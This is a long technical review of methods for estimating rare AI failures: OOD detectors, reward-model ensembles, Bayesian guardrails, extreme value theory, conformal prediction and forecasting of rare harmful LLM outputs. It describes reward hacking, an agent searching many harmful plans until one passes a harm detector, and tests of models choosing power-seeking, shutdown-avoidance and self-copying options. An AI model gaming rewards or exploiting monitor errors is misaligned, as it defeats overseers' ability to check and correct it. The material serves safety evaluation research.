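In tests on ImageNet, SPADE rejected between 25% and 85% of ordinary images when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The 25% figure came from a test with texture images where its AUROC was 0.96, so a detector with an excellent average score can still raise many false alarms. A simpler detector that used the raw distance did slightly better in most comparisons, though SPADE held up better with only a small part of the training data.

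| Detector | What it flags | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExpGuard* | Risky stored experiences | 69–76% | 10% |
| *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* | Risky tool calls | 96% | 37% |
| Sentinel, in the same test | Risky tool calls | 95% | 90% |
| SPADE (Atienza and colleagues) | Unfamiliar images | 95% | 25–85% |

If one case in a million were bad, every detector in the table would raise more than 130,000 false alarms for each true one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more bad cases.

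Atienza and colleagues also prove a guarantee about images that an attacker has altered to get a wrong label. With probability at least 1 − τ, either SPADE rejects the image or the size of the alteration, ε, satisfies

ε ≥ (d_between − d_within) / K

d_within is SPADE's rejection distance, d_between is a distance that nearly all pairs of images with different labels exceed, and K limits how quickly the network's internal numbers can change as the image changes. An attacker therefore has to alter an image more when the classes are farther apart. But the probability is for images drawn at random, and an attacker can search for exceptions. On CIFAR-10, catching 95% of the altered images meant rejecting about 54% of ordinary ones.

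Agents pose a further difficulty because being unusual is not the same as being harmful. Most strange requests are harmless, and a command that deletes a company's records may look like thousands of commands in the training data.

### Reward-model ensembles

An uncertainty estimate can face the same problem without an attacker, because training a model to get high scores also finds inputs where the scores are wrong. Experiments with reward models showed this in 2023. A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people would probably like them, and developers train the language model to get higher scores. Reward hacking is when the language model learns to exploit errors in those scores.

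Many people hoped ensembles would prevent this, since a response that one reward model overrates may not be overrated by the others. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size by fine-tuning each of five base models five times. The base models were trained from scratch with different random seeds. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different base models scored the same 16 responses, they often gave the top score to different ones, more than half the time on two of the tasks.

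Ensembles did help on a summarisation task. Reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with a summary from the original language model. The picks won 90% of the time for an ensemble with five different base models, 87.3% for five fine-tuned versions of one base model, and 85.3% for a single reward model. This suggests that ensembles of language models designed to take less compute will help less, because they usually share a base model.

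But reward hacking continued. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. In other tasks, summaries either doubled in length or became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to responses with these changes, so disagreement between the models could not flag the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the responses far from the original data, where every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong way.

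### Why searching makes the estimate worse

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were that much better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality, such as checking whether an answer is correct.

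They also calculate how much a search can exploit the errors. Suppose the ensemble's average score has errors with standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If a search picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, and there is no constant bias, the winner's expected overestimate is at most

σ · √(2 ln K)

The bound is 2.6σ for 32 candidates and 5.3σ for a million. It grows slowly, but errors that would be extremely rare in random candidates can become typical in the ones selected.

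Suppose a harm detector wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. If an agent tries 10,000 independent harmful plans and uses any that passes, it has a 63% chance of finding one. The detector's error rate is accurate for random harmful plans, but the detector is wrong about every plan the agent uses. Ordinary optimisation for a goal can have the same effect, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

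In a test with five reward models and 32 candidate answers to each maths problem, Afrin and Shihab found that ensembles overstated quality less than single models and picked slightly better answers. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked clearly better answers than the plain average. The researchers also computed an upper bound on the overstatement that doesn't assume normally distributed errors. The bound was valid but too loose to be useful, because they estimated it from only 80 pairs of answers and would have needed about 100,000.

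### The most pessimistic plausible theory

An ensemble's average prediction can miss a harm that only a minority of its members predict. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that instead uses the most pessimistic prediction from any plausible theory.

The guardrail starts with a list of theories about how the world works and a prior probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Before each action, it calculates the probability of harm under each theory. It then takes the highest probability among the plausible theories and blocks the action if that is above a chosen limit.

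To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail sorts them from most to least probable and divides each one's probability by the running total. It keeps a theory if the result is at least α. For example:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Divided by running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.33 | 0.1% |
| C | 8% | 0.08 | 20% |
| D | 2% | 0.02 | 90% |

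The average chance of harm is 3.4%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A, B and C and puts the chance of harm at 20%. With α = 0.01 it also keeps D, and the figure rises to 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability among the plausible theories is never below the true one, at any time or for any action. The data don't have to be independent, and the situation can change over time. This is a much stronger guarantee than calibration on average, and it would cover an action that nobody has ever tried.

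If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, then with enough data the guardrail can use a simpler rule and rely only on the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent's situation rarely stays fixed.

### Priors and computation

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, with a prior probability that isn't too small. If that prior is one in a million and the developer accepts a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below one in 100 million. The guardrail then has to take into account extremely improbable theories, and some of them will probably predict disaster for almost any action.

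Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and an episode ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. There were 1,024 theories with equal priors, so a 95% guarantee needs the guardrail's parameter α to be below about 0.00005. With very small values of α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With moderate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. With large values, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

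More data may not solve the problem for rare catastrophes. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about everything observed so far, but one predicts a catastrophe in a situation that has never occurred. Ordinary data can't change their relative probabilities. If the guardrail keeps the pessimistic theory, it will block the agent in that situation even if the theory is false, but if it drops the theory, it may give no warning of the catastrophe.

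Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case involving records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records will show harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so data cannot distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both theories, and the guardrail could then avoid tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

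The computation is also beyond current methods, because nobody can list all the relevant theories of the world and calculate their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate these probabilities instead. The guardrail would then be a learned uncertainty estimate too, and a poor approximation could miss the pessimistic theory. The paper lists such errors among its open problems, along with how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

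Later work has applied pessimism to reward models, where the calculation is easier. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for a cautious score from a distribution of possible rewards r:

cautious score = −β · log E[exp(−r / β)]

A very large β gives the average reward, and a β close to zero gives the lowest reward. Suppose four of five reward models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it −9. The average is −1, the lowest score is −9, and the formula gives −7.4 when β is 1. If all five models wrongly give the response a score of 1, the result is 1 for every β.

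*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the score. The penalty works if the uncertainty estimate is low for typical responses and high for atypical ones, a property the 2023 ensembles lacked. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative training on a fixed data set can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own new responses.

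## How far can extreme value theory extend a tail beyond the data?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of outcomes more extreme than any on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate a city's once-in-1,000-years rainfall from records that cover only a century or so. A neural network's predictions that far beyond the data depend largely on its architecture and on chance, as the British wind forecasts showed. Extreme value theory relies instead on the mathematical result that the far tails of most distributions take one of a few simple forms, so an analyst can fit such a form to the largest observations and extend it.

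*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares this result to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many kinds of data roughly follow a normal distribution. It also points out that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee there needs an extra assumption. Here the assumption is that the tail has nearly reached its simple form within the range of the data.

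### Two limit theorems

The older theorem is about maxima. Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. It tends to grow with n, so we subtract a number bₙ and divide by a number aₙ to keep it on a fixed scale. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles down at all, then with a suitable choice of aₙ and bₙ it settles to

P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

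The shape parameter ξ determines which of three families the limit belongs to. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−e⁻ˣ).

| Shape parameter | Family | Tail | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Reverse Weibull | Ends at a largest possible value | Uniform |
| Zero | Gumbel | Light, like an exponential tail | Exponential, normal |
| Positive | Fréchet | Heavy, falling like a power of x | Pareto, Student t |

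The other theorem is about excesses, the amounts by which outcomes pass a high threshold u. For a suitable scale σ, which depends on u,

P((Y − u)/σ > x | Y > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)

as u rises towards the largest possible outcome. The right-hand side describes the generalised Pareto distribution, and ξ has the same value as in the theorem about maxima. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e⁻ˣ. When ξ is negative, the probability is zero beyond x = −1/ξ.

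Both theorems cover most well-known distributions, but neither specifies how high the threshold has to be. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that normal data approach their limit so slowly that the shape parameter is negative in practice, although its limit is zero. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time, and at that threshold their formula gives a local shape of about −0.13. The matching generalised Pareto distribution gives zero probability to values above about 5.3 standard deviations, although a normal variable can exceed any value. At four standard deviations, the extended tail gives a probability of 14 in a million when the true value is 32 in a million, and at five its estimate is more than 3,000 times too low.

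### Peaks-over-threshold

Peaks-over-threshold is the usual way to apply the theorem about excesses. The analyst picks a threshold u and finds the share of observations above it, nᵤ/n. The analyst then subtracts u from each of those nᵤ observations and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the results. The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. The chance of an outcome more than x beyond the threshold is then

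P(Y > u + x) ≈ (nᵤ/n) · (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The first factor is estimated by counting, which is reliable if there are plenty of excesses. The second is estimated by extrapolation. Allen and colleagues split tail calibration in the same way, into occurrence and severity.

Choosing a threshold means trading bias against variance. A low threshold biases the fit by including ordinary observations that don't follow the limiting form, while a high one leaves so few excesses that the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. An analyst can look for a compromise by refitting the model at a series of rising thresholds. If the excesses over a threshold u follow a generalised Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ, then those over any higher threshold v follow one with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The estimated shape should therefore level off once the threshold is high enough,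 but it is often hard to see where because the estimates get noisier as the threshold rises.

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods for choosing the threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. They concluded that there is no "correct threshold", because in most data the change from ordinary to extreme is gradual. They applied many of the methods to daily summer rainfall in Padua, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. The fourteen that fit a generalised Pareto distribution or a close relative gave thresholds from 13.6 to 53.1 millimetres and shape estimates from 0.07 to 0.24.

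The 14 estimates of the rainfall expected once in 100 years were still fairly close, from 108 to 125 millimetres. But the record is longer than a century, so these estimates involve little extrapolation. The last column of the table uses the formula above to extend the fits with the lowest and highest estimates to a much rarer event.

| Threshold | Excesses | Shape | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
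|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 mm | 645 | 0.07 | 108 mm | About 210 mm |
| 37.9 mm | 100 | 0.24 | 125 mm | About 400 mm |

A day with more than 200 millimetres of rain would come roughly once in 6,000 summers according to the first fit and once in 600 according to the second.

Another 21 methods, most of which assume a heavy tail, gave 100-year estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres. The lowest estimate is clearly wrong, since the record includes 45 days with more than 48 millimetres of rain.

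### How much depends on the shape parameter

Small differences in shape matter more the further the analyst extrapolates. Suppose outcomes pass a threshold 1% of the time, the scale is 1, and a catastrophe lies 10 units beyond the threshold. The formula then gives:

| Shape parameter | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.01 × 0¹⁰ | 0 |
| 0 | 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 in 10 million |
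| 0.2 | 0.01 × 3⁻⁵ | 4.1 in 100,000 |

With a shape parameter of −0.1, the tail ends exactly at the catastrophe threshold, so the estimated probability of a catastrophe is zero. With a shape parameter of 0.2, a catastrophe is about 90 times as likely as with a shape parameter of zero.

To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a precise estimate of the shape. *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* proves that the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal in large samples. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√nᵤ, as long as ξ is above −0.5. With 100 excesses and a true shape of zero, the standard error is 0.1, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 and includes all three rows of the table. More data help, but slowly:

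| Excesses | Total observations | 95% interval for a shape estimate of 0 | Probability of catastrophe, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 41 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.002 to 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.14 to 1.1 |

These figures fix the scale at 1. A real analysis has to estimate the scale too, but a high shape estimate tends to come with a low scale estimate, so the ranges would be slightly narrower.

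The last row shows how well the method can work when its assumption holds. A million observations would probably contain no catastrophe, yet the fit narrows the probability to within a factor of eight. With 10,000 observations, the fit can't distinguish an impossible event from one that happens 41 times in a million.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how misleading an estimate from 100 excesses can be. Zhou had a small language model complete 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise in the numerical form of its inputs, and scored the completions for toxicity. The top 5% of scores gave 100 excesses for each version. The estimated shapes were 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, which suggested a large effect on the tail. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009. A goodness-of-fit test did not reveal the problem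 in the small sample. Zhou calculates that detecting a true difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 excesses per version.

### When counting does better

An analyst with enough data may not need extreme value theory. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) compares how many samples different methods need to estimate a tail probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence. Plain counting, which divides the number of samples beyond the threshold by the total, needs about 480/p samples, or 480 million for a probability of one in a million.

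An analyst who knows the distribution's family needs far fewer samples. If the data are exponential, for example, the only unknown is the rate at which the tail decays. Ahn and colleagues' formula then requires about 150,000 samples for the same one-in-a-million probability.

Extreme value theory lost its sample-size advantage over counting in Ahn and colleagues' simulations of the generalised Pareto distribution. The fits needed more samples than counting did for probabilities around one in a million or larger, even though the data followed that distribution exactly. Ahn and colleagues note that researchers often apply extreme value theory to probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100, where counting may be the most reliable option.

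This result depends heavily on how the analyst fits the distribution. Ahn and colleagues estimated the shape with a version of Hill's estimator, which uses the logarithms of the largest observations and works only for heavy tails. Maximum likelihood should need far fewer samples when the assumed family of distributions is exactly right. For the distribution they simulated, the standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood implies that estimating a one-in-a-million probability takes about 430,000 samples, roughly a thousandth of the number needed for counting. The comparison is therefore a reason for caution about a common method, but it doesn't set a limit on peaks-over-threshold in general.

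A more basic problem is that some tails approach the generalised Pareto form slowly. Another simulation used outcomes with density proportional to (log(1 + x)/(1 + x))³, where the logarithm slows the convergence. For a probability of about one in a million, the estimate was still not within 10% of the truth after more than a billion samples, at any of the thresholds tried. Simply counting the outcomes that extreme would have reached that accuracy with about half as many samples. An error of 10% is a strict standard, though, and a developer worried about a catastrophic failure might find an estimate within a factor of ten useful.

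Choosing the wrong family of distributions can produce a much larger error. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a data set has a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A normal distribution fitted to these data puts the probability of a value above 16.3 at 4.2 in a million, while a generalised Pareto distribution puts it about 1,000 times higher. A few thousand observations would settle this disagreement, because the Pareto distribution predicts about four such values in every 1,000. Further into the tail, the data may not settle such a disagreement, because two families can differ just as much while both predict less than one event in the sample.

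The usual 95% confidence level is also too low for catastrophes. Suppose an analyst estimates a probability of one in a million, using a procedure that has a 5% chance of missing the truth badly. Someone who assumes the worst whenever the procedure fails must allow for a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the one-in-a-million estimate hardly matters. Ahn and colleagues suggest making the procedure's chance of failure about as small as the probability being estimated. For counting, this takes only about four times as many samples in the one-in-a-million case, because the number of samples grows logarithmically as the allowed chance of failure shrinks. The extra samples protect against bad luck in sampling, but they don't reduce the chance that the analyst has assumed the wrong family of distributions.

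### Finite bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the rank-based method that Pion and Vazquez used to repair Gaussian processes, can't give a finite bound for very rare events. Suppose a tester has recorded a model's error on each of n calibration cases not used in training. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest. A bound at the largest recorded error fails with that probability, and the ranks can't be used to work out how much higher a safer bound should be.

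With n calibration cases, the standard method returns an infinite bound if the permitted failure rate α is below 1/(n + 1). A finite bound for a one-in-a-million failure rate therefore needs at least 999,999 calibration cases.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, add a tail model to get past this limit. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 5% of the calibration errors and use it to estimate how large an error could be at the required confidence level. The single best estimate was often too low in their simulations, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval. To do this they choose two small probabilities that satisfy

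(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α

The bound is the upper end of a (1 − α₂) confidence interval for the error level that a new case exceeds with probability α₁. For a permitted failure rate of one in 10,000, α₁ and α₂ can each be about one in 20,000.

The simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and set the permitted failure rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. On heavy-tailed data, the most cautious version of the method met its target on average in all but one setting, where it fell slightly short. On data with normally distributed noise, the bounds were wider than necessary. In the hardest setting, with 1,000 calibration cases and a permitted failure rate of one in 100,000, the fit used only 50 errors, and the calculation ran into numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions.

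Pasche and colleagues also forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 years for testing. At 99.99% confidence, standard conformal prediction gave infinite bounds. The new bounds were finite, and the river exceeded them no more often than permitted with every forecasting model they used. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a correct bound at that level would fail only about 1.4 times in 38 years on average. A bound that failed at twice the permitted rate would still have about a 23% chance of failing at most once in that period.

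Getting a finite bound means giving up the main attraction of conformal prediction, a guarantee that holds for any sample size. Pasche and colleagues consider this loss unavoidable, because nobody can prove such a guarantee beyond the range of the data without further assumptions about the distribution.

### A robustness score for image classifiers

Researchers have also used extreme value theory in AI safety. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses it to estimate how far an attacker must alter an image before a classifier mislabels it. The estimate, called CLEVER, starts from the margin g, the classifier's score for its chosen label minus its score for a rival. If L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change near the image, then no alteration smaller than g/L can make the rival win.

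For a large network, L is very hard to compute exactly. Weng and colleagues measured the rate of change at 1,024 random points around the image, kept the largest value, and repeated this 500 times. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit, to the 500 maxima and used that limit as their estimate of L.

The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly all images, according to a standard test. The researchers also compared CLEVER scores with the size of the smallest successful alterations found by known attacks, which a true lower bound can never exceed. On two large classifiers, the scores exceeded that size for at most 4% of images. On a third, they did so for up to 25%, though usually by a small amount.

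Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Suppose a developer makes the network round each input to one of 255 levels. The network works almost as before and is just as easy to attack, but its output now changes in small jumps separated by flat stretches. Random points almost always land on the flat stretches, where the rate of change is zero, so CLEVER would rate the network as extremely robust and give the user no warning that the score was wrong. CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, but Goodfellow shows that very steep ramps cause the same problem.

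Later work found that CLEVER was usually accurate but could fail without warning. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared its estimates of L with guaranteed bounds from another method. CLEVER's estimates were about 1% lower on average, but for one network it gave about 127 at one point in training and below 4 at every other point. Only the guaranteed method could show that 127 was an error. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes such estimates as scalable and often tight, but not as formal certificates.

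### When extrapolation is justified

Goodfellow's example works because the random sample misses the places where the network is most sensitive. The same can happen with AI failures if moderate and extreme outcomes have different causes. Suppose an agent's ordinary mistakes follow the worked example with a shape of zero, so they cause a catastrophe 4.5 times in 10 million actions. A separate fault, such as misuse of an administrator password, occurs once in 100,000 actions and is always catastrophic. The true rate is then about 23 times higher than the ordinary mistakes suggest. A test of 10,000 actions has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. If it does miss it, the test's 100 or so excesses would fit a generalised Pareto distribution very well.

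The limit theorem can still hold for the two causes combined, but only above thresholds so high that the second cause dominates, and the test has no data there. Extrapolation is therefore much easier to justify when the same mechanism produces both moderate and extreme outcomes, as with strong and very strong storms.

Even a single mechanism can operate under varying conditions. In Allen and colleagues' example of a misinformed forecaster, each day's outcomes follow an exponential distribution whose decay rate varies between days. Over many days, the outcomes follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter, so they have a heavy tail even though each day's distribution has a light one. If the decay rate is always 1, the chance of an outcome above 10 is 4.5 in 100,000. If the rate averages 1 but has a variance of 0.2, the chance is 4.1 in 1,000. Peaks-over-threshold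 can handle this as long as the sample includes the full mix of conditions.

The mix of conditions also has to stay the same. Belzile and Davison used only summer rainfall because the Padua data are strongly seasonal, and Pasche and colleagues left out the Aare data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift. An agent's conditions can change much faster than a river's, so a fitted tail may soon be out of date, even if it was fitted to many excesses.

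Peaks-over-threshold needs a continuous severity score, such as the number of files an agent deletes, on which a catastrophe is a very high value. A continuous score can still give a misleading fit if it has an upper limit. Zhou's toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, so they couldn't have a heavy tail, but fits to the top 5% of scores from four language models gave shape parameters between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, and fitted the top 1%. The shape parameters fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the generalised Pareto distribution passed the goodness-of-fit test for all four models.

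Some catastrophes happen only when several things go wrong together, such as an agent taking a harmful action while its monitor is failing. A single severity score may miss these combinations. Engelke and colleagues note that no simple family of distributions covers all the ways several variables can be extreme at once, so the analyst needs further assumptions about how the failures are related.

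One possible severity score for a language model is the probability that a prompt produces a particular harmful response. This probability varies continuously, even though each response is either harmful or not. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses such probabilities to forecast the risk from the worst of many future prompts.

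## Can a language model's worst failures be forecast from a small test?

A developer can estimate how likely failures are even from a safety test in which nothing goes wrong, by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures, and that a count of zero doesn't give the failure rate.

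Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal 9,999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When it instead generated 10,000 sampled responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that it makes the model produce a specified behaviour.

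In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence and calculated the model's probability of producing exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the network, even if the probability is one in a billion, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. They also measured the probability of one key word in the sentence and the share of sampled responses that contained that word. The sampled share is closest to what a developer wants to know, but it takes far more computation.

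### A line through the ten highest scores

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Jones and colleagues found that the highest scores in a test tend to rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. A developer can therefore fit a straight line to these scores and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

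Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The score rises by 0.41 between the two, so the line adds another 0.41 for each further factor of ten:

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
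| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of score. The measured probability grew a hundredfold from the first row to the second, and another hundredfold increase would make the one-in-100,000 prompt certain to cause a failure.

A real forecast uses the ten highest scores in the test. The developer estimates S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ, from each score's rank, and fits

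log S(ψ) = aψ + b

by least squares. The forecast for the score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

The limit theorems of extreme value theory justify a straight line if the scores have a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason to expect zero. They argue that a language model's average error falls along a similar line as training continues, and that searching through more prompts is a bit like training for longer. Fixing the shape at zero avoids the noise from estimating it, but a straight line can't account for a heavier tail.

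Extending the line also magnifies small errors in the test. Tripling the elicitation probability of the one-in-1,000 prompt in the example would raise the forecast for the one-in-100,000 prompt from 1.7% to 6%, and cutting that probability to a third would lower the forecast to 0.3%.

### Three kinds of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. In the example, the forecast is about 1.7% for 100,000 prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million is forecast to exceed 10%.

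The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For a failure that must never happen, what matters is the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure across all prompts. This risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is 63%.

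### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 target answers, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit that answer. Jones and colleagues then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on 100 to 1,000 prompts, and used the results to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

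The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

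The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Behaviour | Risk forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful information | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
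| Misaligned choices | Behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. Larger tests reduced the average error, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

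The baseline's forecasts of behaviour frequency were especially poor, off by a factor of several thousand on average. The many ordinary prompts determine its estimate of the tail's shape, and a moderate error in the extreme scores produces a huge error in the estimated number of prompts above a fixed threshold.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on sampled responses, which are closer to real use. They sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the method correctly forecast that a later prompt would exceed 50%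 in 75% of cases.

### Misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a harmful action when no one was trying to make it misbehave. They used about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer writes to set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In one question from their summary, the model chooses between creating new policies for an organisation and analysing existing ones.

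Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The difference was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, with errors of 14 and 18 points. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

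These results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave on a real task. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were synthetic and that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in more open situations.

### How far the line can reach

The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, but a developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects to receive a billion needs to extend it by six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over longer ranges, because each factor of ten adds the same distance along the line. Nobody has checked such a forecast against actual results, since that would take millions to billions of prompts, and the tail is also more likely to change shape over a longer range.

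The method also gives no error bars. A forecast of 1.7% may be based on only ten scores, yet the method doesn't show whether an actual value of 0.1% or 20% would be surprising. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements they would like to see.

The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. In real use, people try new kinds of task and attackers adapt to the model. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations, but their forecasts still have errors from changes in what users send and from differences between the replay and the live system. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the line during deployment, using the highest elicitation probability so far as a measure of how close the model is to a failure. This would catch gradual changes better than sudden ones.

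Some uses of the forecasts need less accuracy. The researchers used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack prompts on a fixed budget and an expensive one that could write fewer. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out why these forecasts go wrong. For the highest score in deployment, they show that

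forecast − actual = noise + curvature − hidden failures + remainder

where the remainder is small for some types of tail but not for all.

The noise comes from which prompts happen to be in the test. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor that depends on how steeply the model's scores rise. With ten scores, the noise makes the forecast too high on average, because the usual way of assigning ranks makes the line too steep. If the tail is perfectly straight, a hundredfold extrapolation to 100,000 prompts gives an average forecast that would be about right for 460,000. The bias grows with the length of the extrapolation. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, and why their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

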